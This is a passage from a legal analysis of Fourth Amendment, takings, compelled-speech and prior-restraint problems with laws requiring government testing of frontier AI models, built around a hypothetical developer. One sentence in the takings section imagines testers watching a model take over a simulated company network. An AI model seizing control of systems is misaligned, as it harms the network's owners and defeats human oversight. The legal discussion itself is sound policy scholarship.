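*Patel* also shows how the government can inspect businesses in an ordinary industry without a warrant. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records about their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. The city could fix this with little extra work. An officer could serve a subpoena, which the owner would have to obey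 unless he asked a judge to cancel or narrow it. An officer who thought the owner might tamper with the records could guard them in the meantime.

In 2019 a federal district judge applied *Patel* to block a New York City ordinance requiring home-rental platforms, including Airbnb, to hand over data on their hosts every month. The judge objected partly because the city was collecting records on a huge scale without any reason to suspect particular hosts. A testing agency's demand would be easier to defend, since the agency would ask for a few models and could explain what it wanted to learn from each. But the ruling shows that a standing duty to deliver something to the government can count as a search even if no inspector visits.

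Judges would probably be stricter if they thought model weights were speech. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police with a warrant search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, but it told courts to apply the warrant rules with particular care when the First Amendment might protect the material. If weights were speech, Tamarack would have a stronger objection to a vague demand for "the model and related files," though not necessarily to the test.

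To satisfy these cases, a testing statute should define covered models by a standard that developers can read. Each demand should specify the version officials want, the kind of access they need and how long they will keep the model. Before any fine begins, the developer should have a few days to ask a judge, or an independent official within the agency, to narrow the demand, and it should have to preserve the model while it waits. Warner's bill gives a developer seven days' warning before a penalty, which allows time to comply but doesn't provide a hearing. A court might let the developer bring an ordinary lawsuit in that time, but Congress could avoid that argument by adding a sentence or two to provide for review.

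Review creates a practical problem for a law that requires immediate access. If officials ask for the model on February 8 and Tamarack contests the demand for two weeks, officials have only one week to test it before the launch. The easiest solution is to require developers to notify the agency earlier, so that any dispute ends before testing is due to start.

### Trade secrets in government hands

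The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Trade secrets can be property under state law, and Tamarack's weights probably qualify as long as the company keeps them secret. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on a pesticide's safety before it could sell the product. Monsanto sued because federal law let the agency publish some of this research and use it when considering competitors' applications.

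Whether the EPA's use or disclosure of Monsanto's data was a taking depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. If the EPA disclosed that data or used it to help a competitor, it could owe Monsanto compensation. After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies knew in advance how the agency might use and publish their data. Monsanto could either accept those terms in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide or keep its data secret and not sell the pesticide, so there was no taking. Monsanto also lost on data submitted before 1972, when the statute promised nothing definite.

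A law requiring Tamarack to submit its model in confidence would therefore be fairly safe from a takings claim, because the company would keep both its model and its secret. If the government promised confidentiality, publishing the secret later could be a taking. It might also be a taking if the NSA used the weights to build its own hacking tools or passed them to another company, so the statute should limit what officials may do with a model as well as who may see it. The current executive order provides only for "appropriate" terms on these matters.

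Congress might try to avoid paying by warning developers in advance that officials could publish whatever they received. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) suggests that a warning isn't always enough. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might benefit public health. The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the law was an unconstitutional taking because publication would destroy the secrets and the state had not shown enough public health benefit to justify the loss. The lead opinion also said that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a benefit the state could exchange for the recipes.

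The Supreme Court has since moved in the same direction. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had to give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court disagreed and distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A court might have to decide whether a frontier model is dangerous in the way pesticides are. The government would have good evidence that it is if its own testers had watched the model take over a simulated company network.

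Even a demand for a copy can be a taking if the owner gets nothing for it. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the appeals court in Washington ruled for a small publisher after the Copyright Office demanded free copies of its books. The publisher already had its copyrights, so it gained nothing by handing over the books. Those were printed books, whereas Tamarack would still have its weights after giving the government a copy. Tamarack could still argue that a mandate without any license gives it nothing in return. The government's best reply is that it wants the copy for a safety inspection. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections are generally not takings.

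A takings claim rarely stops a federal program. Under *Monsanto*, a company that can sue the United States for compensation usually can't get an order blocking the disclosure. The companies in *Reilly* sued a state, however, and the court blocked the law. xAI also made a takings claim against California's training-data law.

### If the weights leak

Suppose Warner's bill has become law. On February 8, Tamarack delivers its model's weights to the NSA, 21 days before launch. The NSA removes the safeguards and runs the model in a government laboratory. On February 20, the altered weights appear on a file-sharing site, and by the next morning thousands of people have copies. Before the leak, a buyer would have paid $4 billion for exclusive rights to the model. Now that anyone can run it, those rights are worth perhaps $500 million.

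If the agency had published the weights deliberately after promising to keep them secret, *Monsanto* would give Tamarack a strong claim for roughly the $3.5 billion difference. But a leak is usually an accident or a crime. Courts generally find a taking only if the government meant to interfere with the property, or if the loss was the natural result of something it had authorized. Theft by an employee, or by a foreign hacker who finds an unlocked server, probably doesn't meet that standard.

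Tamarack would then have to sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. The government would probably argue that its security arrangements were policy choices, which the Act protects from lawsuits, but that defense doesn't always work. In 2005, an appeals court let a drug maker's suit go ahead after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's confidential manufacturing information on its website, because the agency had no discretion to reveal trade secrets. The Act also doesn't cover the negligence of independent contractors, who run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. If the leak came from one of those laboratories, as it might under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Tamarack might have to sue the contractor, which may not be able to pay $3.5 billion.

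A federal employee who reveals trade secrets without authority commits a crime, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that the criminal statute doesn't let the injured company sue. Congress could do more for developers by giving them a right in the testing law to compensation for leaks, even without proof of negligence. That would also give the agency's budget officers a reason to care about security.

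Compensation for a leaked model wouldn't help the people attacked with it. Apple similarly warned in 2016 that the software the FBI wanted could leak and put every iPhone user at risk. There is reason to worry about a leak from the NSA. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the agency's, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers in British hospitals. A frontier model without its safeguards could be at least as useful to criminals as those tools.

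The simplest precaution is to keep the weights on Tamarack's servers and let officials test the model through an API. This would weaken the takings objection and narrow the search. But Tamarack could then see the government's prompts, which may be classified, and officials would have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the company plans to release.

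## Being made to report facts and judgments about a model

To avoid the work of running Tamarack's model, officials could make the company describe it. Suppose a law requires Tamarack to file a test report before the model's March 1 launch. The report must give the model's release date, the computing power used to train it, the tests Tamarack ran, and how often the model succeeded in exploiting a software flaw. Tamarack must also state whether its safeguards are adequate and estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe.

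Every entry is compelled speech, so the First Amendment applies to the whole report, but the government could compel some entries far more easily than others. Much depends on whether an entry is a plain fact about a product and, less predictably, on whether it is controversial.

### A lawyer's advertisement and a ban on promoting electricity

In the early 1980s Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. It didn't mention that they might still owe the costs of the lawsuit, which most clients don't distinguish from fees. Ohio disciplined Zauderer for leaving this out, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. The Court thought that an advertiser has very little interest in withholding a true fact about his own service.

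Under *Zauderer* review, a compelled commercial statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the duty to make it must be reasonably related to the government's interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test are upheld, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

The stricter test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The government must show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it, though it can rely on studies from other places and sometimes on history and common sense. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that encouraged electricity use during the fuel shortages of the 1970s, and it kept the ban after the shortages ended. The Supreme Court agreed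 that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for energy-saving equipment.

Both tests apply only to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. In doubtful cases, judges also ask whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive for making it. A compulsory report to a regulator fits this description badly, since the company files it to comply with the law. If the report isn't commercial speech, a court may well apply strict scrutiny, and the law will probably fail. Tamarack's lawyers would therefore put much of their effort into arguing that the test report has little to do with selling anything.

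### What "uncontroversial" came to mean

The word "uncontroversial" mattered little until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed clinics that served pregnant women, including clinics run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception and abortion, with a telephone number to call. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own and because abortion is hardly an uncontroversial topic.

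California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court thought this notice would fail even under *Zauderer*. The state had shown no real evidence that women were confused, and a center with a "Choose Life" billboard would have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

*NIFLA* left it unclear whether the fact itself or the whole subject has to be uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit took a fairly narrow view of controversy when it upheld a rule in Berkeley, California, about mobile phones. Shops had to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allowed. Scientists disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous, but the court pointed out that the warning didn't make shops take sides in a heated political dispute.

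Later panels of the same court, however, refused to apply *Zauderer* to cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold see these cases as very different from those about abortion, since they involve scientific disagreement but little politics.

If scientific disagreement is enough to make a disclosure controversial, a compelled warning that a frontier model is dangerous would be controversial almost by definition. But a developer can report how much computing a training run used without settling how dangerous AI is. A court would probably find that report uncontroversial if it considered whether the fact itself is disputed, but it might not if it considered whether the subject is. The first approach seems more sensible to me, because politicians can argue about nearly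 any product.

The government would also cite a passage in *NIFLA* where the Court said it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible." That passage supports familiar kinds of warnings, but warnings about frontier models are too new to qualify.

### Whether *Zauderer* covers more than misleading advertisements

Zauderer's advertisement could have misled people. Judges disagree about whether the lenient test applies only when the government is correcting something misleading.

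Those who read *Zauderer* narrowly point out that the Supreme Court has upheld laws under it only when those laws dealt with deception. In *Milavetz* (2010), it upheld a rule requiring bankruptcy lawyers to disclose in their advertisements that they helped people file for bankruptcy. A state has an obvious reason to interfere when it is correcting a misleading advertisement. Supporters of the narrow reading worry that if a state can demand facts for any other reason, it could crowd a company's own message with whatever facts suit the state.

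On the broader reading, the test is lenient because companies lose little by stating true facts about their products, whether or not they have misled anyone. In 2014 the full federal appeals court in Washington accepted this view and upheld country-of-origin labels for meat. Courts have also applied *Zauderer* to warnings about cigarettes and sugary drinks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position that could unsettle many labeling rules if it spread.

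The Supreme Court passed up a chance to settle the matter when it declined to hear a challenge to graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which left rulings for the broader view in place (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The Ninth Circuit has recently avoided the question by applying the stricter *Central Hudson* test and upholding laws that pass it.

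Tamarack would benefit from the narrow reading. It won't have sold the model to anyone before March 1, and it may not have advertised it, so a test report would have no misleading claim to correct. Congress could respond that AI companies in general exaggerate how safe their products are, but it would need evidence. California similarly defended its climate reporting laws by arguing that some companies misled consumers by advertising their concern for the environment. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

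### Two California laws that demanded opinions

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws that made internet companies report on harmful content. Tamarack could cite both rulings as good precedents against at least part of the form.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year. Companies had to state whether and how they defined terms such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. California presented this as a request for information about a product's rules. The court thought the law made companies describe their practices in the state's terms and take positions on what counts as, for example, racism. It held that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X.

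The court suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. This distinction helps laws like California's SB 53, which requires each AI developer to write and publish a safety plan but lets the developer choose the wording. However, the law also requires the plan to address catastrophic risk, so a challenger could argue that the state has dictated the subject and made the company accept that the risk is real.

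*NetChoice v. Bonta* is closer to a testing mandate because businesses had to write the report before a launch. A business that planned to offer an online feature children were likely to use had to assess how the feature might harm them, identify any risk of "material detriment" and address the risk that children would see harmful material. The court held that the requirement made businesses give opinions on a disputed subject and, in effect, act as censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny too, even though the reports were confidential.

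Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that laws requiring AI developers to speculate about future safety risks or bias would fail for the same reasons. Perault also objects that large companies can afford the lawyers such reports require much more easily than small ones. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

Perault may be reading the two cases too broadly. In both, the supposed harm came from people seeing speech, and the companies had to judge which speech was bad. An exploit causes harm by running on a computer. Tamarack can report that its model broke into a test server without expressing any view about what people should read. The comparison is much stronger if the form covers persuasion, misinformation, or plain-English explanations of software flaws.

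### Why drug makers had to explain their prices

A year later the same court upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report on expensive medicines. The law applies if a month's supply costs at least $100 and the price rose by 10 percent or more over the previous year. The manufacturer must report the price, its costs and profit, and the ten highest prices paid for the drug abroad. It must also report "the factors that contributed to the price increase." The state posts most of this online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires it to publish them, and by 2025 it had never published one.

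The drug makers' trade association argued that the question about factors forced companies to justify themselves on a fiercely debated public issue. The trial judge agreed and threw out the whole reporting requirement, although the association had challenged only that question. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a divided panel reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh.

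Koh treated the reports as commercial speech because they give buyers economic information about particular drugs on the market. A debate about drug prices doesn't make a company's distribution costs a political statement, and those costs mean little apart from the sale of the drug. By contrast, people argue about "hate speech" whether or not a social media company has a policy on it.

Koh also distinguished between asking for a company's opinion and asking what it had considered. If a manufacturer raised a price because its supplies cost more, it can report that as a historical fact. The state's lawyer told the court that a short list would be enough: "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return." If the categories imply that companies are to blame, readers will understand that the state chose those categories, just as people know that a cereal company didn't design the nutrition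 label. Companies also remained free to add their own explanation.

The law passed *Central Hudson* review. Oregon wanted to help buyers bargain, and Koh held that the state had a substantial interest in doing so. The trial judge had faulted Oregon for offering no data that reporting would lower prices, but Oregon had never promised that it would. Congress could benefit from describing the purpose of an AI reporting law with the same care, because it would be easier to show that test reports inform officials or customers than that they prevent cyberattacks.

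Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted that the state could demand prices and sales figures, but he thought a company's explanation of its pricing strategy consisted of reasons and opinions, not commercial speech. The Supreme Court may take up the disagreement. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear the drug makers' appeal (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

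### Measured emissions and predicted risks

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of November 9, 2026 covered California's emissions law and a second law that would have required companies to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that the emissions law covers about 1,971 companies and the risk law about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

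The Ninth Circuit let mandatory reporting of a company's own emissions and those from its purchased energy go ahead because the reports gave facts about its operations that mattered to investment decisions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of the reports to "product warnings in capital markets." No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

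The requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions failed partly because the reporting company doesn't have the data and would have to collect it from other businesses or estimate it from industry averages. The court doubted that the results would be accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates.

The court also ruled against the risk-report requirement, and that part of the ruling probably matters most for AI. A company would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to explain how climate change should affect its strategy. The court regarded these as subjective judgments on a contested subject, applied strict scrutiny and held that the law was likely unconstitutional. It thought California could instead offer incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions.

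Tamarack's test scores resemble direct emissions, since the company measures them itself and they describe its own product. A forecast of how the model might affect the world resembles a climate-risk report. The ruling on suppliers and customers could matter to developers that publish their weights. If a law made them report how strangers use or modify the model, they would have to guess, whereas Tamarack can see what happens on its own servers.

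The comparison with emissions isn't perfect, though. California had studies showing that reporting reduced the harm, and nobody has comparable studies of AI test reports. California was also informing investors, while a confidential report to the NSA doesn't inform investors or customers.

The ruling is preliminary and may not last. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws entirely. In his view, company-wide emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The emissions law may survive without the part about suppliers and customers, because it provides that the rest should stand if a court strikes down one provision.

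### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

*X.AI v. Bonta* is the first of these disputes to concern an AI model. California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative models released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their training data that covers its sources, its copyright status, roughly how much there was, when they collected it, whether they paid for it, and whether some of it was synthetic (generated by a computer). They don't have to publish the data or any code. The law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft or national defense.

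The law contains no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition statute. It also doesn't specify how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries and didn't sue. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, that the exemptions made the law content-based, and that California really wanted to root out bias in AI models. When Judge Bernal refused to block the law in March, he noted that the language about bias had come from a labor federation supporting the bill, and not from any legislator or the law itself. He thought a customer could have perfectly ordinary reasons to read a summary. Someone who wants to ask a model medical questions, for instance, may wish to know whether its developer trained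 it on medical data.

The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts from Bernal's opinion show that he applied *Central Hudson*, a test less favorable to the state than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, which would normally call for *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and a law about training data seemed to him even further from that setting.

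That choice gives xAI more to argue about later. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but he accepted that evidence might show that the summaries were of limited use or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI lost at this stage because it had to show that it would probably win, whereas at trial the state would have to justify the law.

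xAI also claimed that the law was too vague. Bernal doubted it, since the statute lists the topics that a summary must address, and xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI's takings claim is that the summaries would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj thinks it could help xAI that the law applies to models from as far back as 2022, before developers knew they would have to publish anything. But the existing summaries weaken the claim, because if California accepts one as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance reveals anything valuable. xAI has not won an injunction on this claim.

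On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient review that it didn't get from Bernal, according to Transformer. The state told the appeals court that transparency for the public was "an important governmental interest," as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the brief compares the required summaries to ingredient lists and points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

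Atkins reports that the judges cited the drug-price and climate rulings at the November 18 argument. Both rulings hurt xAI's case, because in each the court upheld a factual reporting requirement without applying strict scrutiny.

California could win the appeal without getting the rule it wants. The judges might decide only that Bernal was right to refuse a preliminary injunction, or they might uphold the law under *Central Hudson* without deciding whether *Zauderer* applies. Either result would protect AB 2013 for now but leave other AI laws open to challenges that depend on expensive disputes about evidence. Even a broader win would concern facts about training data, so it wouldn't establish that California could make xAI publish a forecast.

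### Telling an agency and telling the public

Congress could require Tamarack to send its report to the NSA in confidence. That sounds less intrusive than making the company post it online, and courts have often treated confidential reports more leniently. But they haven't agreed on a rule.

The government's strongest precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). Large investment managers must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a list of their holdings every quarter, and the commission normally publishes it. Full Value Advisors wanted to keep its holdings secret, but to request an exemption it would have had to describe its strategy and explain why publication would hurt it. It argued that this was compelled speech. The appeals court in Washington disagreed, applying something close to rational-basis review because it saw no attempt to suppress an unpopular idea or manipulate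 public debate. The court considered only what the firm had to tell the commission because it thought it was too early to rule on publication.

An earlier ruling, from 1995, reached the same result on tax reporting. A lawyer had objected to telling the Internal Revenue Service who had paid him in cash, and the court said he was giving the government information, not spreading a message he disagreed with.

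Koh wanted the Ninth Circuit to adopt this approach. Businesses file reports on chemicals, injuries from medical devices and executive pay. If every such report were presumptively unconstitutional unless it counted as commercial speech, courts would have to apply strict scrutiny to much ordinary regulation. Koh would reserve that test for reporting requirements that compel a political or ideological statement. But the panel left the choice open, because it wasn't clear that *X Corp.* allowed this approach and Oregon's law survived either way.

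The choice could matter a great deal to a testing mandate. Suppose a court starts from strict scrutiny and makes an exception only for commercial speech. Public reports can qualify because they help people decide what to buy. A secret report to the NSA about a model that isn't yet for sale helps no buyer, so it may not qualify. The secret report would then face stricter review, even though it burdens the company less. Koh criticized a similar oddity, in which a statement in an annual report could get stricter review than the same statement in a television advertisement.

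The government cannot argue that confidential reports raise no First Amendment problem, because the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *NetChoice*, relying on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). In that case, California required charities to give the state the names and addresses of their major donors. The state promised confidentiality, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website. It also collected the names from tens of thousands of charities, although its investigators seldom used them. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because donors who fear exposure may stop giving, which burdens the freedom to associate with others for a cause.

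*Americans for Prosperity* is of limited use to Tamarack because the company isn't an association of people who might face threats for their beliefs, and the Court didn't treat the donor lists as compelled speech. The case would help if the NSA asked for the names of people who fund or join an advocacy group. It might also lead a judge to ask what officials do with the reports they collect, since it is hard to justify demanding information that nobody reads.

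The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* mainly affects when a group can sue. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded documents from a religious organization that runs pregnancy centers, including some that would identify donors. The lower federal courts thought the organization's lawsuit was premature because the demand had no force until a state court ordered compliance. The Supreme Court let it sue in federal court because the demand was already burdening its right of association. An AI company that received a demand for ordinary test scores would find it harder to show such an immediate injury.

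The analysis may not change much if the agency publishes the scores. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell each potential donor what share of past gifts had reached the charities. The Supreme Court struck this down but said the state could collect the figures and publish them itself, which would inform the public without forcing fundraisers to speak during an appeal. Congress could likewise have an agency collect Tamarack's scores and post them.

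If Congress wanted to keep some scores confidential, the law would need a clear exemption from public records requests, because a report given to an agency in confidence may otherwise become public.

### Sorting Tamarack's six entries

The table orders the entries from the safest for the government to compel to the most open to legal challenge. The answers are invented.

| Entry | Tamarack's answer | Closest comparison |
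|---|---|---|
| Release date | March 1 | How long a drug has been on the market |
| Computing power | 4 × 10^26 operations | A company's own emissions |
| Tests run | 300 capture-the-flag tasks and two cyber ranges | Summaries of training data |
| Exploit success rate | 41 of 100 flaws | A company's own emissions, or perhaps a cancer warning |
| Adequacy of safeguards | "Adequate" | Reports on harm to children |
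| Chance of catastrophe | 1 in 5,000 in the first year | Climate-risk reports |

A release date is among the least harmful facts a company could be compelled to state. Even Perault, who opposes most AI disclosure mandates, would accept a short public fact sheet that included it. The computing figure is also a fact, and Tamarack already has it. Competitors might learn something from the figure, but that is a trade-secret objection, and Congress could largely address it by keeping the figure confidential.

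The list of tests is slightly more open to challenge, because a law could require Tamarack to explain why it didn't run other tests as well as report which ones it ran. The list is a matter of historical fact, but requiring an explanation invites the company to defend itself. Even so, *Stolfi* suggests that the government may ask what reasons a company actually had. Requiring Tamarack to run a particular test mainly regulates conduct, and the speech problem begins when the company must report the result.

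Lawyers would start to disagree over the exploit success rate. It measures Tamarack's own product, which favors the government. Perault thinks a law could conceivably require scores on objective, well-established benchmarks. But readers would also learn from a 41 percent success rate that the product is dangerous, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful. The score also depends on how many tokens the testers allowed and whether the safeguards were on. Without those details, a newspaper might report that Tamarack's service breaks into 41 percent of computers, which the test didn't show.

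Congress could make this entry much safer by specifying the test and requiring Tamarack to report the test conditions along with the score. It should also let Tamarack add an explanation next to the score, for example if the company thinks the test exaggerates the danger because the simulated network had no human defenders.

Whether safeguards are "adequate" is a judgment. Two engineers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough, because one of them is willing to accept more risk. The entry also resembles *NetChoice*, in which businesses had to assess the risks of their own products before launch. The government's best argument is that adequacy concerns how a product works and has little to do with politics. Still, the government could get most of what it needs by asking for facts. Tamarack could describe each safeguard and report how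 many hours its testers spent trying to get past it and how often they succeeded. Officials could then decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

The chance of catastrophe is the entry most open to legal challenge, because the company must make a prediction about a disputed subject, and the outcome depends on what other people do. Nobody can measure it the way Tamarack measured the exploit rate. One honest expert might answer 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and either figure would place the company in a public argument about whether AI threatens humanity. The climate-risk reports failed for very similar reasons. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny and ask why officials couldn't test the model and publish their own estimate.

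A narrower demand might survive. Congress could require Tamarack to hand over any estimate of such risks that it made before deciding to launch. Some developers already make these estimates for their own use. The company would be reporting what it believed at the time, much as Oregon's drug makers report why they raised a price, and "we made no estimate" would be an acceptable answer. But a company that expects to hand over its estimates may stop making them, or deliberately make only reassuring ones.

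## Being made to wait for government permission

Tamarack can hand over its model, file its report and still launch on March 1, unless the law makes it wait for permission. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. If it is, the wait may be a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional, though they relax that presumption for some permit systems. A waiting rule would then have a better chance in court if it looked more like a permit requirement for a rally in a park than an order barring a newspaper from publishing. Its chances would also depend on procedural details, such as how many days officials have to decide and who has to go to court if they refuse.

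### Stopping a newspaper and suing it afterward

In 1927 Jay Near and a partner started *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters, often in viciously antisemitic language. A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed this one. The Supreme Court reversed in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by five votes to four. The officials could still sue Near for libel over what he had printed, but the state could not stop him from printing the next issue. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

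Timing matters a great deal, even when the penalty after publication can be severe. A prosecutor who wants to punish an article has to prove a case against it, and by then readers have seen it and can judge for themselves. An official who can block the article only has to withhold approval, and the public may never learn what it missed. Officials tend to be too cautious because people blame them for harm done by something they approved, and hardly ever for something they blocked. An NSA reviewer with Tamarack's model would be under the same pressure. Defying a court order not to publish is also riskier than publishing and facing prosecution later, since a judge can usually punish the publisher even if the order turns out to be unconstitutional.

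The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), made the government's burden even heavier. The *Times* had begun printing parts of a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration got a court order to stop it. Fifteen days later the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. Its short unsigned opinion said little more than that the government had not justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart supplied the famous test in a separate opinion, where he wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Mark and Scher treat this test as the governing standard, although only one other justice, Byron White, joined Stewart's opinion. White added that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after they published.

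Stewart's test would be nearly impossible to meet for a waiting period that applies to every covered model. Officials test a model because they don't yet know whether it is dangerous, so when the wait begins they can't show that releasing that model would surely cause harm.

### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government persuaded a judge that technical information was dangerous enough to block its publication. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret," and allows the government to ask a court to prevent its disclosure.

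Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and several years old, and noted that this time a statute expressly authorized the order. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let someone build one in a garage. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe a precious right, but wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war.

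The injunction lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

Warren's reasoning would help a government lawyer in a case about AI. He accepted that information could be dangerous if it sped up work that was already possible, which is roughly what people fear from a model that finds software flaws. However, he ruled on one article, with statements from experts who had read it. The American AI Security Act would hold back every covered model, including harmless ones, before anyone had evidence that the model was dangerous. The way the case ended is also a problem for the government, because a court might doubt that delaying Tamarack's model would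 prevent much harm if a foreign developer had already published the weights of an equally capable one.

Mark and Scher discuss *Progressive* mainly in relation to a different policy, classifying AI research. They say an order forbidding a scientist to publish a paper on training methods would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would need hard evidence of danger to defend it. They think a system for approving models should instead be grouped with licenses.

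### Licenses for films, newspaper racks and rallies

A licensing law lets people speak only after they get the government's permission. The Supreme Court has allowed some such laws, subject to conditions it developed mostly in cases about cinemas and the use of city streets.

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Maryland's procedure was slow and favored the censors. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and persuade a judge that the board was wrong, and no law required the judge to rule quickly. In one earlier case the first court decision took four months and the appeal six.

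The Court let film licensing continue but required the censor, within a short, fixed period, either to grant a license or to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The court then had to decide promptly. Justice William Brennan reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor," a board is likely to be less sympathetic to free expression than a judge.

*Freedman* set no specific deadlines, but the Court considered time limits in later cases. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance because 50 to 57 days could pass before the city had to go to court. In 1971 it upheld the seizure of obscene imports after reading into the customs law a limit of 14 days for officials to start a case and 60 more for the trial court to decide it.

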